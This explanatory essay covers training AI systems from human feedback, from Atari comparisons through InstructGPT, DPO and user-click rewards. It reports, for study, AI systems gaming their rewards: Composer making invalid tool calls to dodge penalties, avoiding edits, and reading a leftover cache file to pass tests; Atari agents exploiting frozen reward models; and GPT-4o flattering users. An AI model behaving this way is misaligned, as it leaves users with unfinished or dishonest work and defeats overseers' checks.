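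People saw only 0.55% of the agent's play in an Atari run. They made 5,500 comparisons, each between two 25-step clips, which covered 275,000 of the run's 50 million steps.

The researchers then trained behaviours that had no existing reward, comparing the clips themselves. Besides the backflip, they used 800 comparisons to teach a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300 comparisons, they taught the Enduro agent to drive level with other cars instead of passing them. It did so for much of each run but had trouble when the background changed. These behaviours have no score, so the evidence that the training worked is that people could see the robot flipping in the videos.

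Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, or 0.7 cents per comparison. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns. That conclusion holds for games anyone can judge after five minutes of play, but not for work that needs an expert to judge it.

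### What to ask and which clips to show

The team also ran *ablations*, removing or replacing one part of the system at a time. All of these runs used the simulated reviewer.

One ablation trained the reward model on the true total reward of each clip instead of on comparisons between clips. On the robot tasks, the model learned much better from comparisons, even though a total contains more information than a choice between two clips. This is probably because rewards vary widely in size, which makes totals hard to predict. In the Atari experiments, where the researchers had limited every reward to a narrow range, neither method was consistently better.

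Another ablation, on the robot tasks, used single moments instead of clips, and the results were much worse for the same number of comparisons. Longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame. People needed some time to understand even a short clip, and the additional time they took grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers therefore used the shortest clips for which this initial time was no longer most of the total.

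The 2017 system used active learning to choose the pairs. Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, used each model to predict which clip would win, and sent reviewers the pairs with the highest variance among the three predictions. Like the rule of Houlsby and colleagues, this method selects cases where the models' predictions differ over cases where all the models predict a near tie.

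When the researchers replaced this rule with random selection, performance improved on some tasks. They called the rule a crude approximation and said a system should ideally estimate how much each answer is worth. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, dropped the ensemble because it did no better than random selection and slowed updates to the reward model.

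Later tests gave more favourable results for choosing uncertain pairs. In *B-Pref* (2021), Lee, Smith and colleagues found that this method beat random selection when teaching a simulated four-legged robot to walk, even though the uncertain pairs produced more ties. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) also found an advantage for ensemble disagreement, in a test on a fixed set of recorded behaviour. The advantage was largest when the ensemble started from 50 comparisons. Starting from 25 probably gave too little data to make the disagreement meaningful, and 100 random comparisons were probably enough to train a good reward model anyway.

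Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation for the weak results. Many systems choose pairs from a long record of the agent's past behaviour, and the most uncertain pairs often show things the agent no longer does. The answers may improve the reward model overall but do little to improve the current policy. Restricting the choice to recent behaviour improved results considerably, and taking even 20% of the pairs from the full record made them worse again. But this can't fully explain the weak results, because Ibarz and colleagues took their clips from each new round of play, and choosing pairs by disagreement still didn't help.

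The amount of behaviour in each pair may also matter more than which pairs are shown. In simulated tests, *LEMUR* (2026) reports only a modest gain from choosing uncertain pairs, and a significantly larger effect from the amount of behaviour each pair covered.

### Why the comparisons have to continue

The strangest results came from an ablation that collected every comparison at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any. It played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence.

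At the start the agent plays almost at random, so reviewers see only clips of random play. A reward model trained on those clips may learn only part of the goal, such as not missing the ball. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that no reviewer has judged, and the reward model overestimates the reward in some of them. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explain in *Learning through human feedback* that the agent then has an incentive to pursue those overestimates. Random errors would do less harm if the agent weren't searching for high scores.

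If reviewers keep comparing clips as the agent trains, they soon see the endless rallies and can prefer clips in which the agent wins a point. DAgger also collects labels for the situations the current agent reaches, but with a reward model, training also pushes the agent towards behaviour that the model mistakenly scores highly.

A reward model can fail when reused to train a new agent, even if it has already learned from a whole training run. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from their most successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In none of the nine games did these agents do significantly better than agents whose reward model had kept learning, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. The predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed, because the agents had found loopholes in the frozen model. With continuing feedback,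 scores sometimes dipped in this way, but only temporarily.

### Adding demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues built on the 2017 method because comparisons provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour of human work and can't guide an agent to places it never reaches. If every clip shows the agent wandering around the first room, the reviewer has no clip of more useful behavior to choose.

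The remedy was to start with demonstrations. An expert game tester recorded three to nine runs of each game, or 12 to 84 minutes of play. The agent first learned to imitate these runs and then trained on a reward model, as before. The demonstrations stayed in its training data throughout. In some experiments the system also created comparisons automatically, by pairing clips of the agent's early play with clips from the demonstrations and marking the expert's clip as better.

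The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, about nine hours' work at the researchers' rate of 750 an hour. Most experiments used a simulated reviewer. The table gives average game scores with that schedule. The scores in the last column are from training that included the automatically created comparisons.

| Game | Demonstrator | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
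| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 71,023 | – | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

Demonstrations made the biggest difference in games that require a lot of exploration. Without them, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, however many comparisons they had. In Qbert, demonstrations with about 1,100 comparisons did better than 6,800 comparisons alone. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single run, clearly improved performance. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

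Demonstrations were harmful in Enduro, where the expert played rather poorly and the demonstrations kept pulling the agent back towards the expert's level. In Breakout, the best strategy is to dig a tunnel and bounce the ball around behind the wall. The demonstrator never did this, and marking the demonstrator's clips as better made the agent's results worse.

Comparisons let the agent improve on the play it had copied. With them, it outperformed pure imitation in seven of the nine games, even with only about 1,000 comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues count the results in Pong and Enduro as superhuman, which even perfect imitation of a human player couldn't achieve. In Private Eye, comparisons made performance much worse unless the system also generated some automatically from the demonstrations.

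The reinforcement learning algorithm mattered too. With simulated comparisons and no demonstrations, the 2018 agent scored 1,600 in Enduro, where the 2017 agent had scored 0. In Beamrider, it scored 3,000, while the 2017 agent had scored 10,000. So a low score doesn't necessarily mean the comparisons were bad.

Human reviewers did better than the simulated one only in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Part of the reason was that people gave the wrong answer in 5% to 10% of comparisons, which made little difference in most games but hurt performance badly in Montezuma's Revenge. The reviewers had also tried to coach the agent. In Pong and Breakout they favoured clips in which it hit the ball over clips in which it scored, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised dying, which the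 game's own score does not, and the agent became passive. Rewarding partial progress had helped in Enduro the year before, where getting closer to the next car was a step towards passing it.

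## InstructGPT: demonstrations and rankings in one system

In the Atari experiments, an expert game tester recorded the demonstrations, and a program made most of the comparisons. For its 2022 language model InstructGPT, OpenAI hired one team of reviewers to do both jobs. The company first trained the model on answers the reviewers wrote, and then on their rankings of the model's own answers (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

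Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI had trained only to predict the next word of existing text. Such a model often continues a question instead of answering it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training language models, gives the example of "What is the capital of Italy?", which a model may follow with more quiz questions. In one example the researchers picked, the prompt was a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, and GPT-3 responded with three more requests for stories.

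### Forty reviewers and three sets of prompts

OpenAI found about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates first took a test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. They kept the team small to stay in close contact with it, and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

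Most of the prompts for ranking came from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. Reviewers wrote most of the prompts for demonstrations themselves, because customers rarely sent GPT-3 the plain instructions that the project needed at the start. The computing figures below are for the 175-billion-weight models. One petaflop/s-day is the work a computer does in a day at 10¹⁵ calculations per second.

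| Stage | What reviewers did | Training prompts | Computing (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | wrote answers | 12,725 | 4.9 |
| Reward model | ranked 4 to 9 answers | 33,207 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | nothing | 31,144 | 60 |

Training GPT-3 itself had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so even the reinforcement learning stage added less than 2%.

The reviewers wrote less than the number of demonstration prompts suggests. Many prompts contained a few worked examples, and the researchers made several prompts from one instruction by swapping the examples. The answers were also short. Half of the answers to the reviewers' own prompts had 18 tokens or fewer (a *token* is a word or part of a word).

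### Training on the written answers

Call the prompt x and the tokens of the reviewer's answer y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₙ. Written out in full, the SFT loss from the refund example is

L = −[ln π(y₁ | x) + ln π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)].

Here π(y₂ | x, y₁) is the policy's probability for the answer's second token, given the prompt and the first token. If the tokens of a three-token answer have probabilities of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.9, the loss is 0.69 + 3.91 + 0.11 = 4.71. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so the loss also equals −ln(0.009), where 0.009 is the probability of the whole answer. The later stages also use this probability, written π(y | x).

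The loss depends on the reviewer's exact wording. If the reviewer wrote "I have refunded you in full", making "Your money is on its way" more probable does not lower the loss. The policy also learns to predict the next token only after the reviewer's earlier tokens, not after its own, so it is not trained to recover from a bad start. DAgger addresses the same problem in driving.

After one pass through the demonstrations, the loss on demonstrations held back from training began to get worse, which is normally when developers stop. Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 passes because this improved both the reward model's scores and the ratings from people. Fit to the written answers was therefore a poor guide to which model people would like. The researchers also used the reward model to choose the final SFT model, so the "demonstrations only" model in their results had already benefited a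 little from the rankings.

### One ranking, up to 36 comparisons

For the second stage, a reviewer saw one prompt with four to nine answers, rated each answer from 1 to 7, and then ranked them. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. The 33,207 prompts therefore produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. The researchers dropped the ties and trained on the rest.

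These pairs carry less information than the same number of separate comparisons. If a reviewer ranks A above B and B above C, the pair A and C adds no information. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking without ties carries at most 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 separate comparisons could carry.

The overlap also caused a problem in training. The researchers first shuffled all the pairs together, so each answer appeared in as many as eight training steps. The reward model overfitted within a single pass, learning peculiarities of the training answers that didn't carry over to new ones. They solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same step and averaging their losses. This also saved computing, because the model processed each answer only once instead of once per pair.

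The loss for each pair is the Bradley-Terry loss used in the video-clip experiments. The reward model had 6 billion weights, even when the policy had 175 billion. A larger reward model could fit the rankings better, but its training was less stable and the next stage would have needed much more compute. Since only differences between scores matter, the researchers shifted the scores so that the reviewers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

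Reviewers who worked on the training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. In a separate test, Ouyang and colleagues divided the reviewers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by those four groups and 69.6% of the fifth group's. So the reward model predicted a reviewer's choice about as well as another reviewer would have. But most comparisons had only one reviewer, so the researchers usually couldn't tell whether a choice was a mistake, a matter of taste or something everyone would agree on.

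### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift

No reviewer takes part in the third stage. The policy wrote 256,000 answers to customers' prompts, or about eight per prompt, and the reward model scored each one. The algorithm was *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update. Training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average of [r(x, y) − β ln(π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ × average of ln π_RL(z)

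- **r(x, y)** is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The first average runs over customers' prompts and the answers that the policy currently writes to them.
- **π_RL(y | x)** is the probability that the policy in training gives to this answer, and **π_SFT(y | x)** is the probability from a copy of the SFT model that no longer changes. The logarithm of their ratio is positive if the answer has become more probable since the SFT stage. Its average over the policy's answers is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL, which is zero only if both models give every answer the same probability.
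- **β** sets the price of drifting away from the SFT model. OpenAI used 0.02.
- **z** is a passage from the text that GPT-3 originally learned from. The last term rewards the policy for still predicting such text well.
- **γ** sets the weight of that last term. OpenAI used 27.8.

If the policy gives the refund reply 1,000 times the probability the SFT model gave it, the penalty is 0.02 times the natural logarithm of 1,000, or 0.02 × 6.9 = 0.14. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score advantage of 0.14 means reviewers would pick the refund over the alternative only 53% of the time. A slight preference is therefore enough to offset the penalty for a very large change in behaviour.

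The penalty still mattered. When Ouyang and colleagues tried different values of β, people gave poor ratings to the models trained with no penalty and with β = 2. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. The reward model had learned mostly from rankings of the SFT models' answers, so its scores became less reliable as the policy moved away from that kind of answer. In the Atari games, new comparisons during training exposed loopholes the agent was exploiting. OpenAI could also collect new rankings and repeat the last two stages, but only some of its rankings covered answers from policies trained with reinforcement learning, so InstructGPT relied more on the penalty to keep the policy close to the SFT model.

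### What the rankings added to the demonstrations

The reviewers then compared the models on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They liked GPT-3 least, GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt more, the SFT model more still, and the models from the reinforcement learning stage most. In direct comparisons, they preferred the final 175-billion-weight model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, to GPT-3 with worked examples 71%, and to the SFT model 73% (the margins of error on the last two figures overlap). They even preferred a final model with 1.3 billion weights to the full-sized GPT-3.

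Both percentages come from older models. The 85% is a win rate over a model that often failed to answer the question at all, so developers can't use it to estimate how much RLHF would improve a current model. The 73% is more relevant to the choice between demonstrations and rankings, but the final model also used far more human judgments and about twelve times as much computing as the SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues didn't test how well a model would have done if the reviewers had spent the same effort writing more answers.

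Most of the judges had also supplied training data. To check whether the model had only learned their tastes, OpenAI hired a second group who had supplied none, and this group preferred the final model to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. However, OpenAI hired both groups through the same two companies.

On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, GPT-3's answers were true 28% of the time and both true and informative 25% of the time. The SFT model's figures were 52% and 27%, so most of its gain in truth came from uninformative answers. The final model reached 71% and 69%. But the results depended on the prompt. When the prompt included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless certain of the answer, the SFT model's figures were 85% and 21%, compared with 61% and 32% for the final model.

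The reward model also learned unwanted preferences. The researchers had told reviewers to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and they suspect that this is why the final model hedged even on simple questions. For example, when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it wrote that nobody can accurately predict the result because too many factors are involved. A reviewer can be right to prefer a modest answer in one ranking, but training then pushes the policy towards modest answers on every prompt.

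### The cost on other tests

Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts made the model worse at some standard tests. The table gives the 175-billion-weight models' scores when the prompt included worked examples. Higher scores are better, and each test has its own scale.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | Reinforcement learning without original text | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
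| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC (questions in a conversation) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

OpenAI recovered most of the losses by adding the last term of the objective, which mixes in GPT-3's original training text. This barely changed how much reviewers liked the answers, but it doubled the training time. A stronger drift penalty couldn't replace the added term. In tests on the 1.3-billion-weight model, the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP didn't fully recover even when the researchers raised β to 100 times its normal value.

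Some of the damage came before the reward stage, when the model learned to copy the reviewers' answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the SFT model 15.8 and the final model 15.2, so nearly all of the loss on that test came from the earlier stage.

### DPO: training on comparisons without a reward model

The third stage needs four networks: the policy, the fixed SFT model, the reward model, and a value function that predicts the reward to make learning steadier. The policy must also generate new answers throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to train on the comparisons with only the policy and the SFT model.

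Leave out the term for the original text, and the objective above has an exact solution. The best possible policy π\* is

π\*(y | x) = π_SFT(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies the SFT model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's score. With β = 0.02, if one answer scores 0.14 higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 1,000, the same trade-off as in the refund example. Z(x) makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Nobody can calculate it in practice, because it is a sum over every answer the model could write.

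The next step is to solve this equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln(π\*(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)) + β ln Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Both scores contain the same β ln Z(x), so it cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that the two language models can calculate. Writing π for the policy in training, y_w for the chosen answer and y_l for the rejected one, the DPO loss for a comparison is

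−ln σ(β ln(π(y_w | x) / π_SFT(y_w | x)) − β ln(π(y_l | x) / π_SFT(y_l | x))),

where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. There is still a reward in this formula, but it is now a property of the policy: β times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become since the SFT stage. Training the policy to predict the reviewers' choices trains the reward at the same time.

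In the cracked kettle example, the policy and the SFT model are identical before training, so both logarithms are 0, the predicted chance that the reviewer picks the refund is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If β = 0.1 and training doubles the refund's probability and halves the refusal's, the difference becomes 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.14, the predicted chance rises to 53%, and the loss falls to 0.63. To predict the refund with 90% confidence, the policy would have to increase the refund's probability relative to the refusal's by a factor of 3.5 billion. If the two replies have 40 tokens between them, this means changing each token's probability by a factor of only about 1.7, up in the refund and down in the refusal.

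A comparison produces a larger gradient step when the policy's implicit reward ranks the two answers in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to produce degenerate text.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" compared DPO with PPO at summarising forum posts, using the same human comparisons and a model with about 6 billion weights. GPT-4 judged the summaries against ones written by people, and preferred DPO's 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. Human judges who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. Fine-tuning on only the chosen summaries, as if they were demonstrations, did not significantly improve on the SFT model. In this test, the information in the comparisons was largely in how the chosen summaries differed from the rejected ones.

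The evidence on chat was weaker. The researchers tried one PPO-trained model for the chat dataset but couldn't get it to do better than Pythia-2.8B, a base model without such training. So they compared DPO with a method that generates 128 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. DPO did about as well with far less computation per question.

A developer who uses DPO gives up several things that InstructGPT's reward model provided:

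- **Prompts without judgments.** OpenAI's third stage used 31,144 prompts that no reviewer had worked on. DPO in its basic form can use only prompts that come with a comparison. This did no visible harm in a test on news articles, where DPO beat PPO by 36% to 26% in wins against the human-written summaries.
- **Scores for the policy's new answers.** DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, and as the policy changes, these resemble its own answers less and less. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training method, uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO so that the reward applies to what the policy currently writes.
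- **A separate scorer.** OpenAI also used its reward model to choose between versions of the SFT model. With DPO there is no independent network for this, or for combining people's preferences with other kinds of reward.

DPO doesn't remove the risk of optimizing a flawed score too far, either. Rafailov and colleagues saw chat performance fall slightly late in training and asked whether such over-optimization was the cause, but left the question open.

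### Where people still come in

The largest developers have kept broadly the same three stages but changed who or what supplies the judgments. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) still lists supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, and the training data include human preferences as well as instructions paired with answers. But Google increased the computing for reinforcement learning and shifted its focus to two other sources of reward. *Verifiable rewards* come from a program that checks the result, for example by running tests on code. *Generative rewards* come from a language model that writes an assessment of the answer. Google also used the model itself to help check the quality of the training data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) again lists human-preference data alongside instruction and reinforcement learning data.

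Anthropic still pays people to choose between answers. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, crowd workers help improve the company's models through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which they try to provoke bad behaviour. The company trains the model towards the values in its written constitution, and the training data include text generated by other models. Anthropic says on its transparency pages that the data may also include user feedback and bug reports.

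In 2022 the typical demonstration was a sentence or so from a contractor. AI models can now write many of the examples for ordinary instructions. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists synthetic data from earlier GPT models and specialised models, used for instruction following among other purposes. For harder work, OpenAI paid experienced professionals to create data that represent real tasks from their jobs. It also trains on some users' conversations with ChatGPT, subject to their privacy settings, but doesn't publish how much data comes from each source. OpenAI attributes part of GPT-6 Astra's improved behaviour to changes in how it grades answers during reinforcement learning, but doesn't specifically credit people or AI judges.

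A smaller developer can now go through all the stages without hiring any reviewers. *Rufus-Air* takes its rewards from a reward model that others had already released. It draws some of its prompts from a public set of human comparisons, but uses only the questions in training. Any human preferences in the rewards therefore come from judgments that people made earlier, for someone else's project. *What Broke & Why* describes this as normal, since the judgments in preference training sometimes come from a person but more often from a small network that has learned to predict people's preferences.

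Human corrections remain useful in specialised work where a program can check only part of the result. *FLOORA* (2026) describes a model that designs building layouts. Its developers first fine-tune it on layouts that architects have edited, which are corrected answers like those in the refund example. They then train a reward model on preferences between layouts, and rotate the drawings to create extra comparisons. The final stage adds the reward model's score to the scores from automatic checks. The checks have a fixed range but the reward model's score doesn't, so the developers limit it to between −1 and 1 with the function tanh(score / α), where α is a scale they choose. A score of 2α becomes 0.96, so raising the score further adds almost nothing to the policy's reward.

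## User clicks as reward: Cursor Tab and GPT-4o

OpenAI had to find, test and pay the reviewers whose judgments trained InstructGPT. A company with a popular product also gets judgments from its users, who accept a suggestion or click a thumbs-up as they use it. These clicks cost almost nothing, but users follow no guidelines, unlike support staff who judge an assistant's work as part of their job. The code editor Cursor trained its suggestion feature on such clicks and raised the share of suggestions that users accepted. OpenAI added them to the training for an update to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and withdrew the update within days.

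### Cursor Tab: reward without a reward model

Cursor, renamed Grok Build in November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*), has a Tab feature that predicts a programmer's next edit. The model runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and the programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day in September 2025, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

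Wrong suggestions are distracting, so even a perfect model should show nothing when the code so far isn't enough to predict what the programmer will do next. One solution is a separate filter. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that a rival product, GitHub Copilot, calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor's developers wanted the Tab model itself to learn when to show nothing.

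They start by choosing how likely acceptance must be for a suggestion to be worth showing, say 25%. An accepted suggestion then earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance earns −0.15. The policy does best by showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. For any other threshold t, rewards of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection have the same effect. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

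The developers adjust the weights with a *policy gradient* method:

gradient of the average reward = average of R(s, a) × ∇ ln π(a | s)

In this formula, s is the situation (the code on the screen), a is what the model did, R is the reward, and ∇ ln π(a | s) is the change in the weights that would most increase the probability of doing the same again. Training moves the weights in that direction when the reward is positive and in the opposite direction when it is negative. Suppose the model shows ten similar suggestions and users accept one. The accepted suggestion pushes the weights by 0.75 towards showing such suggestions, and the other nine each push them by 0.25 away, for a net push of 1.5 away. If users accept four, the net push is 4 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 towards showing them.

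The formula works only for actions chosen by the current policy. After an update, the recorded suggestions come from an older policy. Cursor has no reward model to score new suggestions, so it has to give the new version to users and collect their responses before it can update again. This took 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. For example, if users previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. So the gain is almost entirely fewer interruptions. Jackson and colleagues don't report whether the accepted code was correct or saved anyone time.

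### Composer and the loopholes in its reward

Cursor later extended the method to Composer, a coding agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Composer learns mainly in simulated coding environments, but *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) explains that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so Cursor also turns real users' responses into rewards. Each cycle takes about five hours, including tests of whether the new version has become worse at anything important.

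Cursor compared versions of Composer in an *A/B test*, which gives different versions to different users. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%.

Composer also learned to exploit two loopholes. The developers had been discarding examples in which the agent made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file, so Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail and avoided the negative reward. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. The second loophole was that Composer lost reward for bad edits but not for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The developers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward.

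A single reward for a long task also gives little information about which step went wrong. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to correct individual steps, used for a later version of the model. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, for example, the developers go to the point just before the mistake and insert a short hint listing the available tools. They then train the model without the hint to imitate the word probabilities it produced with the hint. Composer 2.5 still found loopholes in tasks graded by automatic tests. In one, it was supposed to rewrite a deleted function but recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file.

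Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to cheat when its judges are real users trying to get something done. If the reward captures what users want, they say, a higher reward means a better model. This is plausible for Composer's two loopholes, because both left the user with unfinished work. It is less plausible for flattery, because a user who enjoys being flattered has no reason to complain.

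### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The most detailed account of the update is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had limited *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong.

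In a made-up example, a user describes a bad business plan, and the main reward scores an honest reply 0.4 higher than a flattering one. The honest reply still wins if one change to the training adds 0.15 to the flattering reply's score, but three such changes add 0.45, and the flattering reply wins by 0.05. OpenAI hasn't published the real scores or weights.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good and the small number of users in the A/B test liked the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model anyway because users had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

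Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, draw on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that OpenAI had tested several candidates on users, and that the winner, known internally as HH, also made users more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and, according to three employees, set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. This seems inconsistent with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy.

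OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained about absurd flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### A similar experiment with published weights

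In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta trained chat models on users' clicks, and report the reward weights it used. Users of the Meta AI chatbot gave a heart, or "Love", reaction to about 0.1% of its messages. Meta trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would receive a heart. It then trained three chat models with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), but different weights for the predicted hearts. Each model received at least a million prompts from real users.

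| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model trained with the highest weight on hearts began saying goodbye for no reason, sometimes in several replies in a row. Both models trained on hearts also became more cheerful and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

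The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chat model, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions. So a developer can predict clicks accurately, get more of them, and still make the model less helpful.

### When the learned score rises and quality falls

Some of the Atari agents trained on frozen reward models kept raising the predicted reward while their game scores collapsed. Researchers call this loss of quality *over-optimisation*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they replaced human reviewers with InstructGPT's reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its judgments as correct. The gold model judged 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on 90% of these judgments,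 then trained policies to score well on the smaller models.

The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve, and this β has nothing to do with the drift penalty in InstructGPT. Setting the slope, α − β − β ln d, to zero gives a peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when d is 4.5. By d = 12.2 the whole gain has disappeared, and any further training makes the policy worse than it was at the start.

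With text, answer length can cause this. If longer answers are nearly always better in the comparisons, the policy may learn to write answers longer than any the reward model has seen, even though the extra text no longer helps.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. The drift penalty only had the effect of stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also calculated the benefit of collecting fresh comparisons during training. If training has k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the gain increases by βd ln k. In the example above, four rounds would raise the gain at d = 4.5 from 1.8 to about 4.3. They didn't test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

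Over-optimisation also affects DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge models trained with DPO and similar methods, and found that the same formula fits their win rates.

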